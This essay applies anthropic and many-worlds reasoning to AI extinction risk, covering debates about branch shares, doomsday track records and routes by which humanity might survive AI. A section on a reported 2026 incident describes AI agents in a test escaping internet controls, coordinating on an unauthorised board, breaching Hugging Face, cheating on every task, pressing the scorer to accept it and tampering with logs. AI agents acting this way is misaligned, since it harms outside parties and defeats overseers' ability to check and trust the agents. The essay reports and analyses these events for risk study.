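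People still live on one planet. A single disaster could therefore reach everyone, a given sum of money is a larger share of the world's wealth than it would be in a galactic civilisation, and anyone can communicate with anyone else almost instantly. Once people live around other stars, a message to even the nearest will take four years. But a second planet would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence, which many who study these risks consider the largest danger. People may also remain on Earth, or at least in the solar system, for many thousands of years. If they do, living on one planet doesn't distinguish this century from the many that follow.

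Economic growth narrows the period further. The world economy was growing by about 3.5 per cent a year when MacAskill wrote. Even at 2 per cent, 10,000 years of growth would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth like ours can't last long. If critical inventions decide the future, people are most likely to make them while technology is advancing quickly. But fast change also makes long-term plans hard to carry out, so people are less able to use the future's sensitivity to small details. MacAskill says that someone who is only 10 per cent confident that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually high growth should be at least 10 per cent confident that it falls within our 10,000 years.

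If we spread that 10 per cent evenly over a hundred centuries, this century gets 0.1 per cent. Raising 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent takes a factor of about 110, which is demanding but far less than 10 million. The evidence MacAskill discussed in 2019, which one ordinary century in a hundred would also have, would raise it to about 9 per cent. If ten centuries in a hundred would have evidence as striking as ours, it would rise to only 1 per cent. MacAskill's estimate in 2019 was between 0.1 and 1 per cent, though he called it very made-up and unstable.

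The even spread may also be too cautious. MacAskill notes that growth in the richest economies already seems to be slowing, and argues from this that we may stay on Earth for a long time. But if rapid growth ends by 2100, it will have lasted only three or four centuries, and this century's share rises to about 3 of the 10 percentage points.

People can build the first superintelligence only once, so the case based on AI doesn't need a comparison between centuries. If superintelligence arrives this century, if it settles the long-run future, and if people alive now can foresee enough to steer it, then we live at an enormously influential time. Suppose the first condition has a probability of 50 per cent, the second 20 per cent if the first holds, and the third 25 per cent if both do. The probability that all three hold is then 2.5 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, and MacAskill's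 warning about biased reasoning applies to each of them, but we can estimate them without starting from a one-in-a-billion prior.

AI has advanced a great deal since MacAskill wrote in 2020, which is evidence mainly for the first condition. It is much weaker evidence for the third, because people can see a powerful technology coming without knowing which of their actions would change how it turns out.

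## Is the outcome of advanced AI already settled, or does it hang on small chances?

Someone who says that AI has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone could mean either of two things. He might think that the outcome is settled and be 90 per cent sure that it is the bad one. In that case, AI will kill everyone in nearly all the branches of history that lead on from today, or in hardly any. Or he might think that the outcome is split, so that AI will kill everyone in 90 per cent of those branches and humanity will survive in the rest. The many-worlds interpretation removes fundamental randomness from physics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) explains, so shares of branches take the place of chances. (A share here is the total weight that quantum theory gives to some branches, not a count of them.)

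You are equally likely to die on either reading, and you could not tell which was right by ordinary updating on your survival, just as you could not distinguish the robust fumes from the sensitive ones that way. But if the outcome is split, humanity is sure to survive in a tenth of branches, whereas if it is settled, there is a 90 per cent chance that humanity survives in only a tiny fraction of them. So anyone who takes comfort in many branches surviving has to show that the outcome is split, which a 10 per cent chance of survival does not do.

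### A program with a bug

In the online exchange about whether humanity has at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving AI research, one writer uses a computer program to illustrate the confusion between a person's uncertainty and the share of branches in which something happens. The program runs for ten minutes, and the correct answer is 63. A huge number of branches split off in that time, but the computer prints 63 in practically all of them. If the programmer made a mistake, it may instead print 62 in practically all of them. Someone who has not checked the program might give 62 a probability of 30 per cent, but this does not mean that the computer will print 62 in 30 per cent of the branches.

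Another participant replied that "practically all" is not "all". If cosmic rays flip any given bit of memory with probability 10<sup>−12</sup>, and a well-protected computer gives a wrong answer only when they flip 200 particular bits at once, the probability of a wrong answer is 10<sup>−2400</sup>. If the world's computers perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second, the first such error should take about 10<sup>2370</sup> years to appear, but in some branches it happens today. This participant thinks it overwhelmingly likely that humanity survives AI in at least some branches, but agrees that most of our uncertainty about AI is not about which branch we will end up in.

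So some branch almost certainly survives, but the same is true of nearly any disaster, and the surviving branches may be as rare as that computer error. This is reassuring only if a large share of branches survive.

A 90 per cent estimate of disaster probably combines luck with uncertainty about how hard it is to make a powerful AI safe. That difficulty is partly a fact of computer science, which must be the same in every branch, like a digit of pi. Suppose you give a 5 per cent probability to the problem being so easy that nearly all branches survive, 85 per cent to its being so hard that almost none do, and 10 per cent to something in between, where half do. Your overall chance of survival is about 10 per cent, and only half of that comes from the in-between case, where luck matters.

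### Seventy-five coin tosses

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a plan that depends on the share of branches that survive. In the branches where humans keep control of AI, they would one day run simulations of AIs that have just seized power, and give ten real planets to each simulated AI that left its humans alive on Earth. An AI that really had seized power could not tell whether it was in such a simulation, so it would have a reason to spare Earth.

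How many planets humans must give up in this bargain depends on how often they keep control. If they keep control in a fifth of the branches, AIs have control in four times as many, so humans must give AIs more than four planets in each human-controlled branch for every planet they want spared in each AI-controlled branch. If humans almost never keep control, they don't have enough planets to offer.

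Nate Soares, of the research institute MIRI, had already raised this problem. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* quotes his warning that a 20 per cent chance of success does not mean 20 per cent of the branches from here succeed. He guesses that the result is "grossly overdetermined" one way or the other, and that we are uncertain only about which way. As an analogy, he said in the same discussion that we might allow more than a one-in-a-billion chance that something can exceed the speed of light, but we don't think one photon in a billion does so.

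Soares added that if we are 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from success, the survivors could barely buy a single star for everyone else, even if they paid with all their matter. Each such coincidence happens in half of the branches, so k of them all happen in a share of

1 ÷ 2<sup>k</sup>

For 75 coincidences, that is about 1 branch in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Any share of the branches converts to bits in the same way. A tenth is about 3.3 bits, one in a million is about 20, and one in ten billion is about 33.

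Soares chose 75 because of the price of a star, not as an estimate of how doomed we are. He guesses that if AI does kill everyone, the branches in which those same people survive are much rarer still. He gives the example of someone undecided between the hypothesis that the facts of computer science let a civilisation bumble its way to safe AI and the hypothesis that our civilisation is nowhere near able to build it. This person gives the two hypotheses even odds, but nearly all branches may have the same outcome.

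Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that 75 bits separate us from the other outcome over as long as five years, because the world seems too chaotic. A nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt the development of computer chips. Meanwhile, the president of El Salvador might hear a good pitch for designer babies and allow experiments that succeed. Events like these wouldn't change any facts of computer science, but they could affect whether people solve the problem in time.

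Matolcsi is probably right about the number. Three independent one-in-a-million events have a combined probability of about one in 2<sup>60</sup>, so if any sequence of that sort could save us in the next five years, many more than one branch in 2<sup>75</sup> will survive. But even if one branch in a billion survived, the outcome would still be settled for most purposes. Matolcsi himself says that the survivors would then struggle to pay an AI for the year's delay that sparing humans might cause. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who took his side in the thread, makes a similar concession about one in ten billion.

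The share depends on what would have to be different for humanity to survive. If survival requires an idea that no one alive is close to having, a chance event is unlikely to change the outcome. If it requires one government to act a year sooner, an illness or a scandal might be enough. Neither Soares nor Matolcsi offers a way to measure this, and both rely on their general sense of how chaotic the world is.

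### Why a settled outcome can still depend on us

Matolcsi asked why Soares works on AI safety if the outcome is so overdetermined, and suggested he might do more good by paying for malaria bed nets. Soares replied that if you lived in a fully deterministic universe and didn't know whether it would live or die, you wouldn't give up on it merely because the answer was already determined. Ben Pace, another commenter, thought the argument had stalled over the difference between the real ratio of branches and our uncertainty about that ratio. He also thought it makes sense to work for a better outcome in a deterministic universe.

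An outcome can be settled because of what people are going to do. Suppose a hundred researchers will solve a problem unless at least fifty of them drop out, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of dropping out through illness or accident. About ten drop out in a typical branch, and fifty or more in only about one branch in 2<sup>77</sup>. Success is therefore more certain than Soares's 75 bits would imply, but it still depends on the researchers, who would fail if they all went home because success was assured.

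A better version of Matolcsi's objection concerns one person's work. Chance affects how much work anyone does, so he supposes that a year from now, the luckiest tenth of branches will contain a few days' more work by people like Soares than the typical branch. If even those branches have almost no better chance of survival, the extra work must have almost no effect. He calculates that a full year of Soares's work would reduce the risk by at most 1 in 2<sup>62</sup>. Matolcsi grants that this could still be worthwhile because so much is at stake, but says that if the figure were 100 bits instead of 75, Soares should work on malaria.

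Greenblatt reverses the argument. Suppose that if Soares had never existed, the risk of an AI takeover would be higher by 1 in 10 billion. A quantum event with roughly even odds could have decided whether somebody equally useful was born, so chance can evidently change the risk by far more than 1 in 2<sup>75</sup>. Over ten years, chance could also give Soares an extra week of work, for instance by sparing him an illness. On the same assumptions, that week would lower the risk by about 1 in 10 trillion.

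Greenblatt admits that his argument is messy because it averages over cases where Soares's work is very useful and cases where it isn't, and this is a serious weakness. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that chance can no longer change the outcome, and you think there is a 1 per cent chance that the world is so finely balanced that one career changes the share of survivors by 1 in 100 million. The expected value of the career is then 1 in 10 billion, as Greenblatt assumes, but there is a 99 per cent chance that neither the career nor any lucky accident makes a difference.

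Both sides can therefore be right. In the example of the researchers, if nobody knows how many the problem needs, and every number from 1 to 200 is equally likely, then one more researcher who is sure to stay raises the chance of success by 1 in 200. That is a large effect for one person, even though about nine times in ten the result was already settled in more than 99.9 per cent of branches. The benefit comes from the cases where the number needed is close to the number at work, and in those cases one researcher's illness could matter too. Soares similarly says that his own choices matter in the worlds where survival is sensitive to them. Matolcsi's objection succeeds only against someone who is certain that ours is not one of those worlds.

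### Fifty years before the end, and one year

Soares and Matolcsi agree on more than they seem to. Soares says that changing 75 bits fifty years ago would very likely have been enough to save us, because quantum events affect who is born and fifty years is long enough to replace much of the population. At the other extreme, he says that people who can already hear an AI's self-replicating factories coming towards them "look very, very dead". His best guess in 2024 was that changing 75 bits at that point would not be enough, but he wasn't sure.

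The same outcome can therefore be sensitive to events in 1970 and almost fixed a year before it happens. For example, suppose humanity survives advanced AI in 10 per cent of the branches from 1970.

| Date | Branches at that date | Share of their futures that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | All of them | 10% |
| Some decades later | A quarter | 37% |
| | Three quarters | 1% |
| One year before the end | About a tenth | Nearly all |
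| | About nine tenths | Almost none |

The average is 10 per cent at every date, because it always covers the same set of futures, but the branches differ more as time passes. By the final year, people in nearly every branch could truthfully call their fate overdetermined, even though a rainstorm in 1970 may have helped to decide it. Whether this is a high-sensitivity world therefore depends on the date of the small changes we have in mind.

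It is uncertain how quickly branches come to differ in ways that matter. In a separate discussion of how quantum noise affects history, one commenter points out that the shuffling of genes when sperm and egg cells form depends on the jostling of single molecules, so children conceived after a split will often have slightly different genes. The commenter expects this to make societies diverge substantially within a few centuries at most, and guesses that noise in the brain changes people's behaviour noticeably sooner, perhaps within weeks and probably within years. These are informal estimates that no one in the discussion tested.

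Branches can also differ in their details and still have the same overall outcome. Another participant doubts that chance could easily have prevented the Industrial Revolution, and suspects that many different starting points would likewise lead to a dangerous AI. Different people would run the AI companies in different branches, but they might face the same competition and make the same mistakes.

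Matolcsi rejects a sharp line between years and decades, because illness, death or scandal can end an important person's career in any year. He puts the yearly chance of this at no less than about 0.1 per cent per person. That supports the view that the outcome gradually becomes less sensitive to small chances as the end approaches. The rate remains unclear, because a replacement may do just what the original person would have done.

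The date also affects who would bargain with the AI to save us. People in a branch that split from ours last week would be almost identical to us and would badly want to save us, but if we are doomed, they almost certainly are too. People in a branch that split off two centuries ago may have done much better, but they would be strangers to us and would have a great many other lost populations to consider. Matolcsi replies that the survivors only need to resemble us enough to make similar plans. Soares later conceded two points to him about whether simulators could offer such a trade, but neither was about overdetermination.

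Small accidents are more likely to change the outcome of advanced AI if they happen early, but being early doesn't help people change it deliberately. In 1970, a couple who went to bed ten minutes later might have changed the outcome, but they could not have known that, or known in which direction. As the outcome gets closer, small accidents matter less, but people understand the problem better and may still be able to change the outcome with a large effort. For example, a treaty between governments might save a world that no run of lucky accidents would, and that world would still count as robust.

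### Splitting the timeline on purpose

If the outcome is the same in nearly every branch, people might try to make it vary. One proposal, from another online forum, is to use quantum random numbers to make decisions that affect the risk of extinction. A device measures a quantum event, and people do one thing if the result is 0 and another if it is 1. Each result occurs in a different branch. Choosing the colour of a house this way would achieve nothing, because an AI that kills everyone would do so in both branches. The proposal is therefore to randomise larger decisions, such as whether a major charitable funder invests in an AI company.

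Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 per cent and two branches would share a fate. The probability that at least one survives is then 50 per cent. If a decision makes their fates independent, that probability rises to 75 per cent. Each branch still has a 50 per cent chance of extinction, so the decision makes no one in either branch safer.

A commenter on the proposal gives an example closer to a real decision. You are considering whether to speed up AI research in the United States. You are sure that one option carries a 98 per cent risk of catastrophe and the other carries none, but you have no idea which is which. If you toss an ordinary coin and every branch follows the same result, the risk is 49 per cent. With a quantum coin the risk is also 49 per cent, but half the branches take the safe option, so at least half are certain to survive. The quantum coin also raises the probability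 that a large share of branches suffers a catastrophe from about one half to 98 per cent.

This holds in general. Let a be the share of branches that would survive if everyone took option A, and b the share if everyone took option B. You may be uncertain about both. After a fair quantum toss, the share that survives is (a + b)/2, and its expected value is

E(a)/2 + E(b)/2

An ordinary fair coin gives the same expected value. If you have any reason to think A is better, choosing A gives a higher expected share than flipping either coin. Randomising cannot raise the expected chance of survival above that of the best option you know of, and it usually lowers it.

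People may also get much of the effect without trying. A coin tossed high in the air collides with many molecules, whose movements are partly random at the quantum level, so with a long enough throw it may land heads in some branches and tails in others. A close decision may likewise already go different ways in different branches. The commenter with the research example also objects that there are so many branches that some would almost surely survive anyway. The proposal's author answers that branches may be highly correlated, and that without a deliberate split, survival might require something as strange as a series of AI researchers dying of aneurysms.

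Whether the guarantee is worth having depends on how one values branches. Someone who values each branch in proportion to its weight gains nothing from it. Someone who believes in quantum immortality expects to survive anyway, so doesn't need it. But a person whose family were hostages might care more about saving at least one of them than about the average number saved, and might feel the same about humanity. The same commenter objects that if it is good in itself that humanity survives somewhere, it may also be bad in itself that humanity dies somewhere, and splitting makes both more likely.

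Matolcsi's bargain would provide a more practical reason. If survivors in one branch can make a deal with AIs to spare people in others, then going from survivors in no branches to survivors in a tenth of them is worth much more than going from nine tenths to all. A later forum post argues from this that civilisations should choose their strategies partly at random. For instance, if a random number fell in the top 5 per cent, everyone would follow MIRI's very pessimistic advice with less argument and more urgency.

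Randomising is not always the best way to avoid other people's mistakes. A commenter on *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox* imagines an exam in which students must guess which fruit the examiner has in mind. You know that an equally clever student has already failed. That student probably said "apple", so avoiding "apple" is better than picking a fruit at random. This improves your chances because the other student's failure is information about the answer, but we have no such information from branches where AI killed everyone.

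If surviving branches could help others, it might be worth choosing between safety plans partly at random. Suppose exactly one of two plans will work, with a 60 per cent chance that it is plan A. If everyone follows plan A, the expected share of branches that survive is 60 per cent, but there is a 40 per cent chance that almost none do. If a quantum device chooses plan B one time in ten, the expected share falls to 58 per cent, but at least a tenth of the branches are sure to survive. Someone who expects those survivors to rescue others could reasonably give up the two percentage points, but someone who thinks each branch must look after itself should follow plan A.

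## What does it show that AI has not destroyed us so far?

We can observe only our own branch of history, in which AI has not killed everyone. Some people find this reassuring, especially because many earlier predictions of doom were wrong. Others reply that the argument is worthless, because nobody would be left to consider it if AI had killed everyone.

The forum essay *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* responds to a version of the argument by Ryan Briggs, who pointed out that many people have predicted the end of the world, or its upheaval by superhuman beings, and that as far as we know they have always been wrong. He also thinks that warnings about AI closely resemble messianic prophecies. In *The Doomers Were Right*, algon33 sets out and then answers a similar argument, based on past fears that television would destroy reading and that coffee shops would destroy the social order.

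Prominent defenders of AI have argued this way. According to Fortune (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that every era has its hysteria and that fear of AI is ours. When another panellist in a public debate said that AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers fifty years ago, and had once thought nobody could breathe on a train going at 50 kilometres an hour.

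*AI Risk and Survivorship Bias* objects that such lists contain only technologies that turned out to be safe. People also warned about airships and certain pesticides, and they were right. The bias comes from choosing convenient examples, so a fair count would remove it. It is not an observation selection effect, because airship fires left plenty of people alive to observe them. If 30 out of 100 past warnings about new technologies were right, a new warning has about a 30 per cent chance of being right before we look at the details, even if LeCun can name all 70 that were wrong.

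A commenter adds that few of these technologies were safe at first. Engines often caught fire until engineers added firewalls and extinguishers. That is a reason for hope about AI if people also survive its failures and can correct them.

### How much survival counts

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* makes a more radical objection. However great the danger was, we could only have observed that the world survived, so for all we know doomsday preachers "may be great at their job".

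Suppose a hundred preachers have each named a date for the end of the world. If each had a 10 per cent chance of being right, humanity would get past all hundred dates with a probability of about 0.00003. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance, the probability would be about 0.90. Our survival therefore favours the lower figure by about 34,000 to 1. As with the Cold War, survival is still evidence even though survivors will always find that every preacher was wrong.

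However, we can learn little about AI from the failures of preachers. To judge what our survival shows about AI, we have to ask how likely it was, on each view of AI, that everyone would be dead by now. If that probability was d, the probability of survival was 1 − d. The table assumes even odds at the start and compares each such view with one on which AI could not have killed us yet.

| Chance the view gave of AI having killed everyone by now | Odds against the view after we survive |
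|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.001 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 |
| 99% | 100 to 1 |

Two people can both be 90 per cent sure that AI will eventually kill everyone and still belong in different rows. One who expected it by 2025 has lost a lot of credibility, while one who expects it only from a machine far more capable than any yet built has lost almost none.

Even where survival is good evidence of safety, it does not show whether we narrowly escaped disaster. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that we depend on luck whenever AI gains a new ability, such as conversation on any topic, because that ability might have been one that could rapidly feed on itself. It compares this to the Manhattan Project, where we were lucky that a nuclear chain reaction could not spread to the atmosphere. But the laws of physics made that impossible, however events had gone. The scientists were lucky only in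 the sense that the answer, which they did not know, was the one they needed, as when a man's life depends on an unknown digit of pi. Similarly, if the way chatbots work prevents conversation from feeding on itself, no small change in events would have made that ability lead to disaster.

### Theories that expect us to be alive

Our survival so far is not evidence against a theory that puts all the danger in the future. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares present such a theory in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run the company Mechanize, whose work, they say, critics expect to destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods will give AI systems preferences very unlike ours. They also argue that engineers can test their methods only on systems too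 weak to kill us, so the methods must work the first time anyone uses them on a stronger one.

Barnett and colleagues answer that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system trained to sound friendly will sound friendly regardless of what it wants. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. They add that humans also show the bad behaviour listed in the online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, such as blackmail, cheating and antisemitism, so it is not evidence of alien motives.

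One commenter responds that some dangers would not appear until systems were very capable, and that a logical argument can be sound before anyone has data. Another says that an AI's motives need not be alien to be dangerous, since a selfish human with superhuman intelligence could also be disastrous. Both replies explain why the theory might be true despite the lack of evidence, without adding any evidence for it.

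Whether friendly behaviour counts against the theory depends on what the theory predicts. Suppose it gives a 10 per cent chance each year that an AI system will seriously defy its developers, while a more optimistic theory gives 1 per cent. One such incident then favours the pessimistic theory by 10 to 1. A year without an incident favours the optimistic one by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. It is therefore consistent to give an incident much more weight than a year without one. But ten years without an incident would favour the optimistic theory by about 2.6 to 1, so those years can't be ignored.

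The dispute about the "first try" is more directly relevant to whether outcomes depend on fine details. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many stages between powerless and unstoppable. They note that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They say that OpenAI made its language models much more controllable by releasing them, observing problems and fixing them. If that continues, no single mistake has to decide the outcome. A commenter doubts that it will, because early humans had little power over other species until a further gain in intelligence suddenly gave them a great deal. If AI crosses such a threshold unnoticed, a small mistake just beforehand could decide the outcome. But every available method might fail at that point, in which case the mistake would make no difference.

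### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The main model involved was unreleased, and the agents were running with reduced safeguards.

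At OpenAI's request, staff of two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the behaviour of a group of AI agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says there were about 1,200 agents, each in its own supposedly isolated environment. Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheat, and also tried to tamper with logs.

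This breach could not have ended humanity, so the anthropic shadow cannot hide incidents of this size, and we can treat them as ordinary evidence.

The breach is strong evidence that capable agents may break rules together to get a good score, but much weaker evidence that they want to harm people. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Barnett and colleagues had already named exploiting flawed scoring as one of the most plausible risks from AI, so they too would expect cheating. They should be more troubled that the usual process of noticing and fixing problems did not work in time. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

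The news site CyberScoop (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged more than two months earlier, and that it was a failure of alignment (giving AI the goals its developers intend) as much as of security. This suggests a lasting cause rather than a fluke. A breakout also becomes more likely with more agents. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1 per cent chance of finding a way out, a breakout would have been almost certain, with only about a 6 in a million chance that none would succeed, though its date and target might have depended on chance. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance, there would have been an 11 per cent chance of a breakout, and one agent's lucky discovery could have determined whether it happened. Because the agents shared messages, a single discovery could also have spread to hundreds of others.

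OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards the company uses in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If that is right, and someone would have acted on the alarm, turning on an existing safeguard might have stopped the breach. The people running the test could have foreseen this benefit, so it would be a case of leverage, though only over one breach and not over the survival of humanity.

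Much about the incident remains unknown. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their work does not cover how the behaviour arose in May. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Experiments can help to answer the last question, which is about sensitivity, because researchers can rerun the same agents with small changes, as they cannot with a historical event like the Cuban missile crisis.

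### Which ways of surviving need luck?

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the breach a major warning shot and says it might be the last we get. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider what such warnings could achieve. They describe four main ways humanity could survive AI for thousands of years, and treat them as layers of protection that would all have to fail before AI destroyed us. Their descriptions make it possible to sort these by how much luck they need, though they do not do so themselves. The table splits one of the four, a ban, into two routes, and adds a rarer route that they also mention.

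| Route | Why humanity survives | Robust or sensitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Extremely powerful AI is too hard to build | Robust, because the difficulty is a fact of science |
| Ban after reflection | Governments become convinced of the danger | Robust if the case persuades nearly everyone, sensitive if it depends on a few leaders |
| Ban after an accident | A disaster frightens people into agreement | Sensitive to the size, timing and cause of the accident |
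| Alignment | Powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy us | Robust if most training methods produce such AI, less so if only a few do |
| Oversight | People detect and disable every dangerous system | Increasingly sensitive the longer it has to work |
| Incredible good luck | Hostile AI tries to destroy us and fails every time | Sensitive |

To bring about a ban, an accident must persuade enough people and leave someone alive to impose the ban. Small accidents are likely but persuade few people, and accidents become rarer as they get larger and more persuasive. AI must also clearly be the cause, and there must be no easy fix. The Hugging Face breach meets the condition about cause better than the one about fixes, since OpenAI has responded with a list of fixes.

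Accidents have stopped or slowed some technologies but not others. Cappelen and colleagues cite the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the accident at Three Mile Island, which injured nobody but helped hold back nuclear power in the United States. But cars kill more than a million people a year, and no country has banned them for that reason. Cappelen and colleagues also point out that no lesson from such accidents has yet lasted a thousand years, as a ban on AI might need to.

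In another hypothetical example, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody feels the need for a ban. Ten years later, a stronger system evades the device and destroys humanity. The outcome is extremely sensitive to the device, but its designers could not have known that it would do more harm than good.

Oversight has to keep working for as long as dangerous systems exist. If it has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing fatally each year, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five thousand. Humanity would not last as long on luck alone. If each attack by a hostile AI has an even chance of failing, the chance that the first ten all fail is about one in a thousand.

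Cappelen and colleagues estimate the overall danger by multiplying the chances that each of the four main layers fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of holding, the risk of destruction is 6.25 per cent. The risk is about 66 per cent if each layer has a 10 per cent chance of holding, and 1 in 10,000 if each has a 90 per cent chance. Destruction is therefore 6,561 times less likely at 90 per cent than at 10 per cent, and survival is about three times as likely. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly say that survival is 6,561 times as likely.

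Our survival so far does not help us tell which of the routes lies ahead. If no AI system has yet been able to destroy humanity, we would be alive today whichever route lies ahead, or if none does.

### Can future survival affect what happens now?

Some writers think selection is evidence about which route we will take. Karlin, in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, argues that only worlds that survive AI will remember or simulate their past. He relies on the strong self-sampling assumption, a version of SSA in which you treat your present moment of experience, rather than yourself, as a random draw. From this he infers that we probably live in the past of a world that survives. If we do, and powerful AI is near, dangerous and hard to align, something will have to delay it.

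Karlin expects a catastrophe by the early 2030s that falls short of extinction. His two candidates are a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, where factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, and a biological attack that people link to AI and that makes the technology taboo. He guesses that a conventional war would delay AI by about five years and a nuclear war by decades. He admits that the whole theory may be false, and also gives ordinary reasons for fearing a war over Taiwan.

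It is easy to defend the more modest claim that events which make humanity more likely to survive AI are more common in surviving branches than in branches overall. KvmanThinking (2025), in *What are the surviving worlds like?*, asked other forum users what life would be like if humanity survived. One answered that a nuclear war or a biological attack had probably set AI back. Suppose a war over Taiwan breaks out in 10 of 100 branches, and humanity later survives AI in half of the branches with a war but only a tenth of those without one. Humanity then survives in five branches with a war and nine without, so about 36 per cent of surviving branches have had a war, compared with 10 per cent of all branches.

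But that does not make a war 36 per cent likely. The war would come before the AI disaster, when people are still alive in all 100 branches, and people in 90 of those branches see peace. Most of these people die later, but that does not change what they saw.

Karlin tries to avoid this problem by counting simulations. Suppose each of the 14 surviving branches runs 99 simulations of its own past, each with as many people as the original. Of the resulting 1,486 histories, 505 (34 per cent) include a war. But the chance of war has risen only because 1,386 of the histories are simulated, so we are probably in a simulation. Among the 100 original histories, the chance is still 10 per cent. The result also depends on what the survivors choose to simulate. Under the bargain Matolcsi proposes, they would simulate worlds in which AI had just seized power.

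The commenter who compared Karlin's theory to belief in a psychic power rejects it outright. Another accepts the sampling but thinks a five-year delay is far too short, because most observers would have to live between the war and advanced AI, and that would take about a thousand years at our present level of civilisation. This second commenter assumes that AI will still kill everyone once the delay ends. A short delay could be enough if people used it to make AI safe, but Karlin does not count on that.

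Miller and Turchin reach a similar idea from quantum immortality, without needing simulations. They imagine someone who sees a 10 per cent chance that he is wrong about the danger of AI, and a 1 in 128 chance that humanity survives a real danger through quantum luck. They ask which he should expect if he is certain to survive. One possible answer is that he will see lucky events even before the danger arrives. Miller and Turchin call this a "future anthropic shadow", and suggest that a growing risk of war over Taiwan might be an example. They admit that they have not shown how future survival could affect earlier events. They also note that the shortage of AI chips, which others had taken as a sign of this shadow, was hard to reconcile with Nvidia's apparent plans to make three million H100 chips in 2024.

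They also raise a serious problem with their own reasoning. In their puzzle about the digit of pi, comparing the ways of surviving gave odds of about 14 to 1 that the man's guess was right. But he could also reason that his guess has a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the coins are certain to save him. He should then expect to survive because of the coins. Quantum immortality therefore gives opposite answers depending on the order in which he does the calculation.

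Planning only for the futures in which one survives sometimes makes sense. An investor saving for 2050 can ignore the branches where everyone is dead by then, because money will be worthless there. In the example of the 100 branches, she should plan as if there were a 36 per cent chance of a war before 2050. This reasoning does not require quantum immortality. But a man deciding whether to leave Taipei next year should use 10 per cent, because his decision will also affect him in the branches where everyone dies by 2050.

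A forum essay against the anthropic shadow generalises this point through the question of what instructions you would give your future self before the danger began. Suppose a man must take a pill every night. Either all the pills are harmless or each has an even chance of killing him, and he thinks these two possibilities are equally likely. Each night he must state the probability that the next pill will kill him, and the more accurate he is, the more money his daughter receives, whether or not he lives. What should he plan to say if he has survived five pills?

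If he refuses to learn from his survival, he will say that the next pill has a 25 per cent chance of killing him. But someone who takes deadly pills survives five of them only once in 32 times, so after surviving five he should think the odds are 32 to 1 that his are harmless. That leaves a 1 in 33 chance that his pills are deadly, and half that chance, 1 in 66, that the next one kills him. Telling his future self to answer 1 in 66 also earns his daughter the most on average. He would not want his future self to treat survival as a special kind of evidence, because the payments also matter to him in the cases where he dies.

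The argument works against quantum immortality only for someone who cares about each branch in proportion to its weight, including the branches where he is dead. A believer who cares only about the branches where he lives can reject it, but he would then have no reason to provide for his family after his death.

A well-timed war would be slight evidence of a protective force. If the force would make the war certain, and ordinary politics alone would give it a 10 per cent chance, the war is ten times as likely if the force exists. Someone who had given the force a probability of one in a million should raise that to about one in 100,000. If lucky interruptions kept happening until he believed in the force, he should expect it to keep protecting us, whereas the anthropic shadow is supposed to be a reason to fear that our luck will run out.

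## Should one act as if outcomes were sensitive?

People who want to reduce the risk of extinction can reason rather like the investor who plans only for the futures in which she survives. If the world is robust, their work won't change whether humanity survives, so they should plan for the worlds in which their work could affect this, even if those worlds are unlikely.

Suppose a woman gives a 10 per cent probability to a high-sensitivity world in which her project would raise humanity's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points. Otherwise the world is robust and the project would achieve nothing. The expected gain is

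(0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0) = 0.01 percentage points

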